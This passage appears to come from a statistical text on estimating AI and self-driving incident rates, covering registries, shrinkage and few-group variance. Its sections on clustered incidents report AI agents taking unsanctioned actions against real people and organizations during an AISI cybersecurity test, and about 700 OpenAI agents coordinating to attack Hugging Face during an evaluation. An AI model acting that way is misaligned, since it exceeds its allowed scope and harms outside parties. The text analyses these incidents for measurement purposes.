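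The human benchmarks differ much more. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in San Francisco and 65% fewer in Los Angeles, and most of that contrast comes from the human rates, which differ 2.7-fold. Someone who compared the percentages alone might conclude that the cars drive far better in San Francisco. (The benchmarks include an adjustment for crashes that people don't report, and Waymo notes that underreporting may vary from place to place.)

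Waymo has an interest in these results, so an outside check is useful. In *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) reports an analysis of federal crash reports from 2021 to 2024. Researchers removed hundreds of duplicates and also dropped about a quarter of the reported crashes because the automation was off, the car was not on a public road or no real crash had occurred. They judged that a person would probably have reported only 22% of the remaining 736 crashes to the police. Waymo cars operating without a human driver had 64 of those crashes over about 50 million miles, or 1.3 per million miles, which is 68% below the human rate.

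IIHS found 81% fewer injury crashes, almost the same as Waymo's own figure of 82% for a longer period. The IIHS results for police-reportable crashes varied more between cities, from 76% fewer in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the cars had driven few miles.

The same researchers counted 50 police-reportable crashes for Cruise and 10 for Zoox but could not calculate a rate for either, because only Waymo discloses its driverless miles. Outsiders have to estimate the mileage of other operators. EVXL's *Tesla’s Own Data Shows Its Robotaxis Crash 4x More Than Human Drivers* (2026), a trade blog's account of a Bloomberg analysis, reports 14 crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles for Tesla's driverless taxi service in Austin, or 17.5 per million miles. The Poisson interval is about 10 to 29 per million, not counting any error in the mileage. If the cars had driven 1.2 million miles, the rate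 would be 11.7 per million.

Tesla's 17.5 and Waymo's 0.67 are not comparable, because the first figure counts every reported crash and the second counts only crashes with injuries. Raw totals are also misleading, but they make Waymo look worse. Electrek reported that by June 2026 Tesla had 18 incidents in the federal data and Waymo had roughly 697. Electrek attributed the gap to exposure, because Waymo operates about 3,000 driverless taxis and Tesla had very few on the road.

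### Several incidents in one run

Incidents involving AI agents can cluster within a single test run. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found such a case in its own work in July 2026. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge, spread across seven models. Staff had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organizations.

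The 122 runs contained 19 actions, an average of 0.156 per run. If the number of actions per run followed a Poisson distribution with that mean, each run would have a 1 − e^(−0.156), or 14.4%, chance of containing at least one action, and about 18 runs would contain one. Only 10 did, so the actions were concentrated in fewer runs than expected by chance.

Part of the reason is that the models differed.

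| Model | Runs | Actions | Runs with at least one action | Runs expected from a Poisson model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 17 | 9 | 14 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Five others | 44 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

But the clustering also appears within Mythos 5. If its 17 actions had been spread independently across its 43 runs, the chance of them falling in nine or fewer runs would have been about 1 in 3,000.

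A gamma-Poisson model that matches both the 19 actions and the 112 runs without any has a k of about 0.08 and a variance three times its mean. The 19 actions therefore give an estimate of the average rate about as precise as six independent actions would. A plain Poisson model would give an interval too narrow by a factor of √3.

Even this is probably too optimistic, because the runs were not independent either. AISI states that the 19 cases "were not separate incidents" and came mainly from one sustained line of activity by one agent. Later agents found and reused accounts and other material that an earlier one had left behind. A run-level correction can't account for this, and the data may amount to only a few independent observations. AISI had also misconfigured the task in some runs so that it seemed impossible to solve within the rules, which could have raised the rate in those runs.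 AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behavior is in other conditions.

### What counts as one event?

In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reported the following month that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. The incident would count as one event in a register of attacks on companies but about 700 in a register of agents that broke their rules.

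The choice changes the apparent precision as well as the count. The share of agents taking part was 58%, and if they had acted independently, the 95% interval would be 56% to 61%. But METR found that they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, so one agent's decision could influence many others. With an intraclass correlation of 0.5, any number of agents in one group would provide no more information than two independent agents. The 58% figure describes this group well but is nearly worthless as a forecast for another group of 1,200 agents, because the next group might not attack anything.

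The evaluation is the natural unit for measuring how often an evaluation leads to an attack, and the denominator is the number of similar evaluations that OpenAI ran. To measure how widely an attack spreads once it begins, the natural unit is the agent, but estimating how much that spread varies would require data from several separate attacks.

There is no agreed rule for counting AI incidents. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) list unsolved questions in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, including when one incident ends and another begins, and whether a recurring failure counts once or many times. Existing definitions also disagree about near misses. The AI Incident Database includes an "alleged harm or near harm event", whereas the European Union's AI Act defines a serious incident by harm that has occurred. AISI found no evidence that the 19 actions in its tests caused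 real-world harm, so they would appear to qualify under the first definition but not the second.

### Why public registries cannot give rates

The expected number of reports in a registry is a product of three quantities:

expected reports = λ × x × r

Here λ is the true incident rate, x is the exposure, and r is the probability that an incident reaches the registry. If reports double from one year to the next, an analyst can't tell from the count alone which of the three has changed. With a measure of x, the analyst can estimate λ × r, but still needs r to get λ.

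In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared monthly incidents in the AI Incident Database, which one of them developed, with collision reports from California. The database draws on media coverage. California's record is much more complete because the state requires companies testing self-driving cars to report every collision. The correlation between the two monthly series was 0.123. The researchers also sorted the months of each series into six phases, such as "rapid expansion". The two series were in the same phase 15.3% of the time, compared with 9.7% expected by chance (kappa = 0.062).

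Small numbers partly explain why the database tracks the collision rate poorly. It has about 0.6 self-driving incidents a month, and a Poisson count that low is mostly noise. Even if its expected value were exactly proportional to the number of collisions, and the collisions had a standard deviation of half their mean, the correlation would be only about 0.36. Media reports are also more likely to cover serious crashes, while the mandatory record includes minor ones, so the two series partly measure different things.

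Abraham and colleagues divided the database's incidents by miles driven and found that the rate fell over four years while the raw count stayed flat. They take this to suggest that wider use, rather than greater danger, explains the number of incidents. But the decline had a p-value of 0.274, so the data are also compatible with no change in the rate.

Most kinds of AI harm have no measure of exposure comparable to miles driven. For deepfakes, Abraham and colleagues used a negative binomial model with a substitute for exposure, based on how many users of the code-sharing site GitHub had starred eight popular software projects. They also used Google searches to adjust for public attention. They estimated that a lasting rise began in March 2022, about a year before the raw counts surged. This date held up when they changed the model's settings, but those checks cannot show whether stars track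 the number of deepfakes people make. If use grew faster than stars did, some of the estimated rise in risk would actually be a rise in use.

The Agent Incident Registry has a narrower scope and more detailed records. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, collected 602 candidate reports about AI agents and merged duplicates to get 487 records, each with a source and a supporting quotation. They state plainly that the records cannot be used to estimate how often agents fail, how risky a vendor is or how well a safeguard works. (Their employer sells security products for agents, which they disclose as a conflict of interest.)

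One reason is selection. Overall, 38% of the records involve actual harm, but this figure depends on how the events became public.

| How the event became public | Records | With actual harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack seen in real use | 110 | 92 |
| Failure with no attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Vulnerability disclosed to the vendor | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

If security researchers published twice as many demonstrations next year, the share of incidents with actual harm would fall even if the agents stayed the same.

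The same mixture of disclosure types can create false patterns. Among records of generative systems in which the agent itself acted, 54% of those about fully autonomous agents involved actual harm, compared with 8% of those about assistants. Most of the assistant records are vulnerabilities or demonstrations, which rarely involve harm at any level of autonomy. When Kumar and colleagues weighted each group in the full registry to the same mix of disclosure types, the figures were 45% for fully autonomous agents and 42% for assistants.

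The records also depend on one another. Of the 336 records about generative systems in which the agent acted, 24% involved actual harm. Treating each record as independent gives a 95% interval of 20% to 29%, and grouping records by website gives 15% to 38%. The wider interval is about what 50 independent records would give. Removing the largest source, an independent research site, raises the share to 31%.

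Finally, incident records differ in scale, since one may cover a single deleted database and another a campaign with thousands of downloads. When a safeguard works, it seldom leads to a report.

Companies could supply much of the missing information. Pan and colleagues recommend logging each agent failure with exposure in task-hours or tool calls, and with the version of the model, its memory and its permissions. But even internal records can miss incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of cloud services for generative AI in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents.

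### Finding new kinds of failure

One well-documented case in a registry is enough to show that a kind of failure exists, even if the registry can't be used to measure its rate. Suppose a new failure occurs once per million sessions, people run ten million sessions, and one incident in five becomes public. The expected number of reports is two, and the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−2), or 86%. An evaluator testing the system for 1,000 sessions would almost certainly miss the failure. The expected number of reports would also be two if the failure were ten times as common and one incident in fifty became public, so readers can infer almost nothing about the rate from the number of reports alone.

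Kumar and colleagues used their registry to check the coverage of InjecAgent, a benchmark of 1,054 cases that tests whether agents follow malicious instructions hidden in the output of their tools. Every case involves an attacker, so InjecAgent would miss the 92 failures in the registry that don't, including cases where agents ran destructive commands or published something nobody had asked them to publish. The comparison reveals this gap but doesn't show how much testing effort it deserves, because the number of records doesn't measure how often these failures happen.

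Aviation has long used reports like this. NASA runs a voluntary reporting system for pilots and others, and Kumar and colleagues point out that the system's operators also warn against using its reports to estimate the total frequency of incidents or a stable trend.

Abraham and colleagues also want panels of experts to decide which phase a type of harm has reached, as health agencies do during an epidemic. In their trial, they read the self-driving incidents and identified three turning points: Waymo's first California incident in 2016, Cruise's arrival in 2022 and its withdrawal in 2023. These reflect changes in where and how much the cars drove, as they acknowledge, not in how dangerous each mile was. They made the judgments themselves after analyzing the official collision data, so the trial doesn't show what an independent panel could do without such data.

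A registry with no reports is much weaker evidence about the incident rate than one with many. If the expected number of reports is three, there is a 5% chance of seeing none. After ten million sessions without a report, an analyst who knows that every incident becomes public can rule out rates above 0.3 incidents per million sessions with 95% confidence. If only one incident in fifty becomes public, that limit rises to 15 per million.

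## Shrinkage of estimates for single runs and deployments

A training run tested on few items, or an operator with few miles driven, can look much better or worse than it really is. Shrinkage corrects for this by moving each estimate toward the overall mean, and it moves estimates based on weaker data further.

### How far to move

Suppose a run scores y and the mean over all runs is μ. The shrunken estimate is μ + w(y − μ), where w is the share of the run's distance from the mean that the analyst keeps. That distance is the run's true effect u, with variance τ², plus a sampling error e, with variance s². The estimate therefore misses the truth by we − (1 − w)u, and on average the square of the miss is

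w²s² + (1 − w)²τ²

The first part is luck that stays in the estimate, and the second is real difference that shrinkage removes. Raising w increases the first and reduces the second. The sum is smallest when ws² = (1 − w)τ², which gives

w = τ² / (τ² + s²)

An analyst should multiply each group's distance from the mean by the share of observed variance that comes from real differences. If chance produces half the variance in scores, each estimate moves halfway to the mean.

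In the earlier five-run example, the scores were 62, 65, 61, 68 and 64%, with τ² estimated at 2.9 and a sampling variance of 4.6. The weight is 2.9 / (2.9 + 4.6), or 0.39. The best run is 4 points above the mean of 64%, so its estimate moves from 68% to about 65.5%, which is also the best forecast of its score on 500 new items. The worst run's estimate moves from 61% to 62.8%. If μ and τ are right, the typical error falls from 2.1 points to 1.3.

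### Why the total error falls

The derivation assumes that the groups come from one population. In *Estimation with Quadratic Loss* (1961), James and Stein proved a result that doesn't need this assumption. For three or more means estimated from independent, normally distributed measurements with equal variance, shrinking all the estimates toward any fixed point gives a lower expected total squared error than using the raw values, whatever the true means are. With one or two means, no method has a lower expected error than the raw values for all possible true means.

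In practice, analysts usually shrink toward the average of the data, which takes at least four groups. The weight is then

w = 1 − (k − 3)s² / Σ(yⱼ − ȳ)²

where k is the number of groups. For the five runs this gives 1 − 2 × 4.6 / 30, or 0.69, against 0.39 from the moment estimates. Five runs determine the weight only roughly. They also limit the gain, because even if all five were equally good, the expected total error would fall by only 40%. With 18 equal groups it would fall by 83%.

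Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, tested shrinkage on baseball data. For 18 players who had each batted 45 times early in the 1970 season, they predicted the batting average (the share of successful attempts) over the rest of the season. Shrinkage kept 21% of each player's distance from the group average. On a scale that gives every player the same sampling variance, the total squared error was 17.56 for the raw averages and 5.01 for the shrunken ones.

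This is because players at the top of an early table are partly there by luck. The top four all did worse later, and the bottom three all did better. Thurman Munson's average, for example, rose from 0.178 to 0.316. According to *Limiting the Shrinkage for the Exceptional by Objective Robust Bayesian Analysis* (2025), even predicting the overall average, 0.265, for every player would have been far more accurate than using their individual early records.

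But the guarantee covers only the total error. Shrinkage made the prediction worse for three of the 18 players, including Roberto Clemente, whom Efron and Morris had chosen because he was an unusually good hitter. He batted 0.400 at first and 0.346 over the rest of the season, but his shrunken estimate was 0.290. Efron (2010), in *The Future of Indirect Evidence*, calls this the "Clemente problem". With k groups, a single group's expected squared error after shrinkage is at most about k/4 times that of its raw value, or 4.6 times with 18 groups.

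Efron and Morris also tried limiting how far any estimate could move. One version cut the worst case from 4.6 to 1.5 and kept 80% of the expected saving. It raised Clemente's estimate to 0.351, very close to the truth, but lowered Munson's from 0.244 to 0.218, further from his later 0.316, because 45 attempts are too few to distinguish an exceptional player from an unlucky one.

### Four operators and a newcomer

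For incident counts, the gamma-Poisson model does the same job. A gamma distribution with shape a and rate b has mean a/b and variance a/b². If an operator has N events over exposure x, the updated distribution for its rate is a gamma with shape a + N and rate b + x, so the shrunken estimate is

(a + N) / (b + x)

The prior acts like a previous record of a events over an exposure of b.

The California disengagement data are an example. Each company's mileage is its number of events divided by its rate. The steps are then as follows, with rates per thousand miles.

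1. The four rates, 0.083, 0.120, 0.225 and 0.593, have a mean of 0.255 and a variance of 0.0543.
2. The chance variance of each rate is the rate divided by the exposure. The average over the four companies is 0.0018.
3. Subtracting leaves a between-company variance of 0.0525.
4. The shape is 0.255² / 0.0525 = 1.24, and the rate is 0.255 / 0.0525 = 4.9 thousand miles.

Now suppose a newcomer has 4 disengagements in its first 5 thousand miles.

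| Operator | Thousand miles | Raw rate | Weight on its own data | Shrunken rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 2,699 | 0.083 | 99.8% | 0.083 |
| Cruise | 1,283 | 0.120 | 99.6% | 0.121 |
| Pony AI | 191 | 0.225 | 97.5% | 0.226 |
| Zoox | 98 | 0.593 | 95% | 0.58 |
| Newcomer (invented) | 5 | 0.80 | 51% | 0.53 |

Zoox's estimate is (1.24 + 58) / (4.9 + 97.8), which barely differs from its raw rate. The newcomer's estimate is (1.24 + 4) / (4.9 + 5), about a third below its raw rate. The weight on an operator's own data is x / (x + b), so it reaches one half after 4.9 thousand miles.

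This calculation treats disengagements as independent. If the newcomer's disengagements were as clustered as Waymo's, with about twice the Poisson variance, the weight on its own data would fall to 34% and the estimate to 0.44.

### A dangerous deployment with little data

Shrinkage is risky when a new operator really is much worse than the rest. Suppose its true rate is 1.5 disengagements per thousand miles, about six times the average. Over 5 thousand miles it would have 7.5 disengagements on average, and its shrunken rate would average about 0.9. That estimate is roughly 40% too low, and the error would not average out across similar operators. After 50 thousand miles the estimate would average 1.4, but the operator would already have driven those miles at the higher rate.

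Shrinking the estimates for all operators with a bad start usually brings them closer to the truth, because most of these operators are nearer to average than they look. But the estimates will be too favorable for the few that are as bad as they look, and a regulator may care more about those few than about average accuracy.

### Counting groups above a threshold

Shrunken estimates also vary less than the true values. If the true values have variance τ², the raw estimates have variance τ² / w and the shrunken estimates have variance wτ². With the five-run figures, the standard deviations are 2.7 points for the raw estimates, 1.7 for the true values and 1.1 for the shrunken estimates.

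Suppose the developer trains 1,000 runs from this recipe and wants to know how many have a true score below 61%. If run effects are bell-shaped, about 39 do. About 137 have a raw score below 61%, but only about 2 have a shrunken score that low, so counting shrunken scores would greatly understate the number of low-scoring runs.

Adding up each run's probability of being below 61% avoids this. A run with a 30% probability contributes 0.3 to the count, and over many runs the total is about 39.

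When groups differ in how much data they have, the two kinds of estimate also flag different groups. Gelman and Price (1999), in *All Maps of Parameter Estimates Are Misleading*, show this with measurements of radon, a radioactive gas, in homes in 274 US counties. To isolate the effect of sample size, they assumed that a county's true level had nothing to do with the number of homes measured, and set each cutoff to flag 10% of counties overall. Their formulas give these chances of a flag:

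| Homes measured in the county | Flagged by raw average | Flagged by shrunken average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 2% |
| 6 | 10% | 10% |
| 100 | 7% | 13% |

All these counties are equally likely to have high radon. A list of the worst AI deployments would have the same fault. Ranking by raw rates would overrepresent small operators, while ranking by shrunken rates would underrepresent them.

### Ranks

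Shrinkage can change the ranking of groups a lot when they have different amounts of data, though it leaves the ranking unchanged when the amounts are equal. Efron and Morris applied it to rates of toxoplasmosis, a parasitic infection, in 36 cities in El Salvador. The city with the highest raw rate was 29% above expectation, with a standard error of 30 points. Its shrunken rate was 3.5% above expectation, which put it twelfth. The city that ranked first after shrinkage had a raw rate 21% above expectation, with a standard error of 4 points.

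Neither order shows how uncertain the ranks are. An analyst can estimate that uncertainty by drawing a plausible true value for every group from the fitted model, ranking those values, and repeating this thousands of times. Longjohn and colleagues describe the procedure for AI benchmarks, using either Bayesian draws or bootstrap samples. In the five-run example, the run that scored 68% has only about a 60% chance of having the highest true value, even if μ and τ are exactly right.

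The analyst can use the same draws to identify the top 10% of groups fairly, by marking the highest tenth in each draw and reporting how often each group was marked. Gelman and Price point out that a county with no data would be marked in one draw out of ten, as it should be when nothing is known about it.

Ranking also encourages people to label a fixed number of cases as failures, whether or not any are. *Statistical and Clinical Aspects of Hospital Outcomes Profiling* (2007) recounts the criticism that an early US government program labeled a predetermined number of hospitals as having quality problems, even when chance could explain their excess deaths. Researchers proposed multilevel models partly to address this problem.

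### When a group is known to differ

The methods so far shrink estimates for groups toward one common mean, which makes sense only if the groups are exchangeable. *Mortality Rate Estimation and Standardization for Public Reporting* (2015) calls the belief that shrinkage can do no harm an illusion, and shows what can happen when groups aren't exchangeable. It examines Hospital Compare, a US government service that published hospitals' death rates. Hospitals that treat few patients tend to have higher mortality, but they also have the least data, so a model that ignored volume pulled their estimates strongly toward the overall mean and hid their higher mortality.

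Its remedy is a group-level predictor, which moves each hospital's estimate toward the mean of hospitals with similar volume. This matters more when volume is strongly related to outcomes. *Statistical and Clinical Aspects of Hospital Outcomes Profiling* identifies the same hidden assumption but notes that volume is only weakly related to deaths from coronary bypass surgery.

The newcomer's case is similar if new operators tend to do worse. If first-year operators average 0.60 disengagements per thousand miles and the prior still counts as 4.9 thousand miles of driving, the newcomer's estimate rises from 0.53 to 0.70. The choice of peers can matter even more. If an analyst excludes Zoox as not comparable, the remaining three companies have a lower mean and a much smaller spread, and the newcomer's estimate falls to 0.24.

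A heavy-tailed distribution is more useful when the analyst expects a few exceptional groups but can't say which. If a sixth training run scored 50%, perhaps after a loss spike, the bell curve with the mean and variances from the five-run example would move its estimate to 58.6%, which is implausibly high. If the analyst instead assumes that 5% of runs come from a much wider bell curve, with a standard deviation of 10 points, the estimate moves only to 50.6%, because a score 14 points below the mean almost certainly belongs to that wider group. The run at 68% still moves to about 65.6%.

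*Limiting the Shrinkage for the Exceptional by Objective Robust Bayesian Analysis* also addresses the Clemente problem by giving the group average less weight when there is reason to think an individual is exceptional. The gain can be small. When *Learning from a lot* (2017) replaced the bell curve with a mixture on the baseball data, the estimates for extreme players moved only slightly less toward the average. A heavy tail helps when a group's own data are strong enough to show that it is unusual, as with the sixth run's 500 items. The newcomer's data are weaker, since 4 disengagements where an average operator would be expected to have 1.3 could still be bad luck.

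### Deciding under a safety limit

Suppose a regulator will restrict any operator whose true rate exceeds 0.8 disengagements per thousand miles. Zoox and the newcomer both have shrunken rates below the limit, and the newcomer's is lower. But the newcomer's rate is also much less certain, so under the gamma-Poisson model the probability that its true rate exceeds the limit is about 13%, compared with less than 1% for Zoox.

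Luettgau and colleagues make a similar point about AI capability thresholds. If a developer decides that a score of 25% on a dangerous-capability test is cause for concern, it makes little sense to treat 24.9% as harmless and 25.1% as risky. They argue for decision rules based on probabilities instead.

A rule of this kind also needs the costs of the two possible errors. Let p be the probability that an operator exceeds the limit. Leaving it alone has an expected cost of p × C(miss), and restricting it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C(false alarm). Restriction is the cheaper choice when

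p > C(false alarm) / (C(false alarm) + C(miss))

| Cost of a miss relative to a false alarm | Restrict if p is above | Newcomer (13%) | Zoox (under 1%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | Leave alone | Leave alone |
| 4 times | 20% | Leave alone | Leave alone |
| 9 times | 10% | Restrict | Leave alone |
| 19 times | 5% | Restrict | Leave alone |

A decision rule that used only the shrunken mean would lead to no action against either operator in any row. Comparing the mean with the limit is roughly the right rule when acting unnecessarily and failing to act when needed are equally harmful, which is rarely true in safety decisions.

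The rule treats all misses as equally bad. Pan and colleagues measure risk as the probability of a violation times its average severity, and note that most failures of AI agents are harmless while a few are catastrophic. When severity varies that much, the analyst should calculate the expected harm over all plausible rates, because most of that harm may come from a small chance of a very high rate.

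The regulator can sometimes also wait for more data. If the newcomer drove another 5,000 miles under close supervision without a disengagement, the probability would fall from 13% to about 1%. If it had four more disengagements over those miles, the probability would rise to 18%. The regulator can weigh that information against the harm that might occur during those miles.

Exceedance probabilities are meant for decisions about individual operators and are poorly suited to ranking them. Gelman and Price found that a list of the counties most likely to exceed a level also depends on sample size. If the level is close to the mean, the list favors counties with many measurements, because more data makes a small excess more certain. If the level is very high, the list favors counties with few measurements, because a very high value is harder to rule out with less data.

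### Reporting both values

There is a good case for publishing both raw and shrunken estimates. The shrunken rate is a better guess at how the operator will do next. The raw rate, with its count and exposure, records what happened, and anyone who disagrees about which operators are comparable can use it to redo the calculation. A later meta-analysis also needs the raw rate, because combining already shrunken estimates would shrink them twice.

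A large gap between the two figures is also informative. From the newcomer's 0.80 and 0.53, a reader can see that the estimate depends about as much on other companies' records as on the newcomer's own. Someone who saw only the 0.53 might think it as reliable as Zoox's 0.58.

Publishing two numbers lets an operator advertise whichever is more flattering. A regulator can reduce this problem by stating beforehand which number it will use for which decision, and by publishing the probability of exceeding the limit beside them. The same table should also give the mean and spread of the prior and list the operators it is based on, since leaving out one company cut the newcomer's estimate by more than half.

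## What can be inferred from a few groups

A multilevel model estimates how much groups differ by comparing them. With the four self-driving companies, it has only four values to compare, however many miles each company has driven.

### How well a few groups fix a standard deviation

Suppose an analyst knew every group's true value exactly. If the values come from a bell curve with standard deviation τ, the sum of their squared distances from their mean, divided by τ², follows a chi-squared distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom, where k is the number of groups. The 95% interval for τ then runs from

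estimate × √((k − 1) / q₉₇.₅) to estimate × √((k − 1) / q₂.₅)

where 2.5% of that distribution lies below q₂.₅ and 97.5% below q₉₇.₅.

| Groups | Lower limit, as a multiple of the estimate | Upper limit | Upper limit divided by lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.52 | 6.3 | 12 |
| 4 | 0.57 | 3.7 | 6.6 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 2.9 | 4.8 |
| 10 | 0.69 | 1.8 | 2.7 |
| 30 | 0.80 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 0.88 | 1.2 | 1.3 |

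The upper limit for τ is further from the estimate than the lower limit is, because a few groups can easily have similar values by chance even when τ is large. Reducing the standard error of the estimate to 10% of τ takes about 50 groups.

Sampling error makes matters worse. In the five-run example, the observed variance was 7.5 squared points, of which 4.6 came from the choice of items. The interval for the total variance is 2.7 to 61.9. Subtracting 4.6 leaves a run-to-run standard deviation anywhere from 0 to about 7.6 points, around an estimate of 1.7. Testing each run on a huge number of items would remove the 4.6, and if the estimate stayed at 1.7, the interval would shrink to between 1.0 and 4.9. Further items would not narrow it at all. (Even that assumes a bell curve, and five runs often miss an occasional outright failure.)

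The same pattern appears in real data from the agent leaderboard that Hardy and colleagues analyzed. They estimated these standard deviations, in log-odds, from all nine benchmarks together.

| Source of variation | Groups | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks within a benchmark | 1,117 | 2.41 | 2.25 to 2.58 |
| Models | 54 | 0.78 | 0.52 to 1.07 |
| Scaffolds | 13 | 0.79 | 0.06 to 1.74 |
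| Benchmarks | 9 | 2.45 | 1.39 to 4.21 |

The estimated variation is almost the same for models and scaffolds, but the scaffold estimate is compatible with anything from almost no variation to a great deal. If the 13 scaffold effects were known exactly, the formula would give an interval of 0.57 to 1.30. The actual interval is much wider because 11 of the 13 scaffolds appear on only one benchmark, which makes it hard to distinguish a generally good scaffold from one that merely suits its benchmark.

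Some useful quantities don't depend on the poorly known variance. Anand reports the smallest difference between two systems' average scores that would stand out from noise:

1.96 × √(2 × error variance)

The error variance includes the system-by-item and system-by-judge interactions, but not the variance between systems. For MT-Bench, with 30 questions and one judge, the noise floor is 0.63 points on the five-point scale, with an interval of 0.60 to 0.66. Across Anand's data, the noise floor is known to within about 7%, while the interval for the variance between systems is wider than the estimate itself. That is about the width to expect with 42 systems, since the chi-squared formula alone gives an interval from 32% below the estimate to 63% above it. Reliability coefficients are uncertain too, because they have the variance between systems in the numerator. The noise floor can still be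 used to check published improvements. All 17 improvements on MT-Bench that Anand recovered from published papers were below it, with a median of 0.17 points.

The 7% figure is conditional on the chosen panel of judges. Dropping three of the nine judges raised MT-Bench's reliability ceiling from 0.600 to 0.798, outside the nine-judge interval of 0.46 to 0.72. That interval accounts for chance variation among panels of the same kind, but not for the choice of a different kind of panel.

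### Why the estimate is often zero

The moment estimate of τ² is zero whenever the observed variance is no larger than the sampling variance. With few groups this happens often, even when the groups differ. The table gives the probability of a zero estimate for equal-sized groups.

| True τ, compared with each group's sampling error | 3 groups | 5 groups | 10 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 63% | 59% | 56% |
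| Half as large | 55% | 48% | 38% |
| Equal | 39% | 26% | 12% |
| Twice as large | 18% | 6% | under 1% |

In the five-run example, an estimate of zero is weak evidence that the runs are alike. Identical runs would give that estimate 59% of the time, and runs with a true run-to-run standard deviation of 1.7 points would give it 35% of the time, so it is only 1.7 times as likely if the runs are identical. In the earlier variant with an observed variance of 4.0, the estimate is zero, but the 95% interval for τ still reaches 5.3 points.

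An analyst who treats an estimated between-group variance of zero as the true value will shrink every group's estimate too far, all the way to the overall mean. The standard error of that mean will also be too small, because the model will treat outcomes from the same group as independent.

Hardy and colleagues warn that estimates of exactly zero make a breakdown of variance look cleaner than it is. They fitted an ordinary logistic multilevel model to each of nine benchmarks. On three benchmarks with only two scaffolds each, the estimated share of variance due to scaffolds was 0.000. A Bayesian fit of the same model gave shares of 0.085, 0.090 and 0.181.

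As a partial remedy, Anand reports a negative variance component as zero but keeps the negative value when adding components together, since replacing it with zero would bias the total upward. He computes intervals by simulating new data from the fitted model, because the usual estimate plus or minus two standard errors assumes symmetry, which estimates of variances near zero lack.

### Corrections for an average over few groups

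A conventional confidence interval for the mean is too narrow when τ is uncertain. If an analyst uses the usual multiplier of 1.96, and the groups are equal in size with normally distributed means, a nominal 95% interval contains the true mean 81% of the time with three groups, 88% with five and 92% with ten.

The simplest correction is to take the multiplier from a t distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom, where k is the number of groups. For five runs the multiplier is 2.78, which widens the interval for the mean from 64 ± 2.4 to 64 ± 3.4. It is 4.30 for three groups and 12.7 for two.

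The Hartung–Knapp correction, common in meta-analysis, combines that multiplier with a standard error based on how much the sites' results actually scatter:

SE² = Σ wₖ(yₖ − μ̂)² / ((K − 1) Σ wₖ)

Here μ̂ is the estimated mean, and wₖ is the same weight as before, 1 / (τ² + sₖ²). The formula works even if the estimate of τ² is zero, but it can give too narrow an interval when the results happen to agree closely. If the five runs had an observed variance of 1.0, the interval would be ± 1.2 points, narrower than the ± 1.9 points due to chance in the items alone. Some analysts therefore use the wider of the two intervals.

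For models with crossed factors or unequal groups, the Kenward–Roger correction enlarges each standard error to allow for error in the estimated variances and calculates suitable degrees of freedom for each coefficient. Both corrections apply to averages and regression coefficients, so they give a developer a more accurate interval for the recipe's mean score but do not reduce uncertainty about the spread between runs.

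With only a few tasks, a test that assumes no particular distribution may be unable to produce a small p-value. In Lamberti's sign-flipping test, six tasks have only 2⁶ = 64 patterns of signs, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/64, or 0.031, even if all six differences point the same way. After he corrected for testing six groups of tasks, no p-value could fall below 0.19. With five tasks, the minimum is 0.0625 even before correction, so the test could never reach the conventional 0.05 threshold. He repeated each task 13 times, but repeats don't lower these minimums because they don't add sign patterns. He therefore reported the results for each group of six tasks as descriptions and based his conclusions on sets of 18 or 36 tasks.

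### What a prior for τ adds

A Bayesian analyst can use a prior to rule out absurd values of τ. In the standard reference, *Prior Distributions for Variance Parameters in Hierarchical Models* (2006), Andrew Gelman found that a uniform prior, which treats all values of τ as equally plausible beforehand, generally works well but leads to overestimates of τ when there are fewer than about five groups. For those cases he recommended a weakly informative prior that makes very large values improbable, such as half of a heavy-tailed bell curve. He also criticized a popular prior, the inverse-gamma with tiny parameters, because users assumed it was neutral when the results could depend on how tiny the parameters were.

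The five-run example shows how much the choice of prior matters. A half-normal prior is the right-hand half of a bell curve centered on zero, with its width set by its scale. All values below are in percentage points, and the upper limits are the 97.5th percentiles.

| Prior for τ | Median before the data | Upper limit before the data | Median after the data | Upper limit after the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
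| Uniform | none | none | 2.4 | 10 |
| Half-normal, scale 5 | 3.4 | 11 | 2.0 | 6.4 |
| Half-normal, scale 2 | 1.3 | 4.5 | 1.3 | 3.8 |

In the last row, five training runs and 2,500 test results barely changed what the analyst had assumed. The main objection to using priors with few groups is that much of the resulting interval comes from the analyst's assumptions. This objection is weaker when the prior is based on evidence. A developer who has measured the spread between runs for ten similar recipes, for example, can reasonably use those measurements to set a prior for the eleventh. But readers need to see the prior and at least one alternative, or they will think the interval comes from the data alone.

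A default prior can also be badly wrong for the scale of the data. As a check on their method, Hardy and colleagues also fitted linear models that treat failure as 0 and success as 1. On AssistantBench, with its two scaffolds, the ordinary linear model gave scaffolds 0.000 of the variance and the Bayesian one gave them 0.377. The Bayesian model used its software's default prior, with a scale of 2.5. That is reasonable in log-odds, but the standard deviation of a success rate can't exceed 0.5, and about 85% of the prior's probability lies above that. The 0.377 probably says more about the default than about scaffolds, and the 0.000 is no better. (Their main results use log-odds, where this mismatch doesn't arise.)

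### The newcomer's rate under other values of τ

The newcomer's estimated rate of 0.53 disengagements per thousand miles depended on a spread estimated from four companies. The true spread could be from 0.57 to 3.7 times that estimate, by the formula for four groups. Repeating the calculation at both ends of that range, with the mean fixed at 0.255, gives these results.

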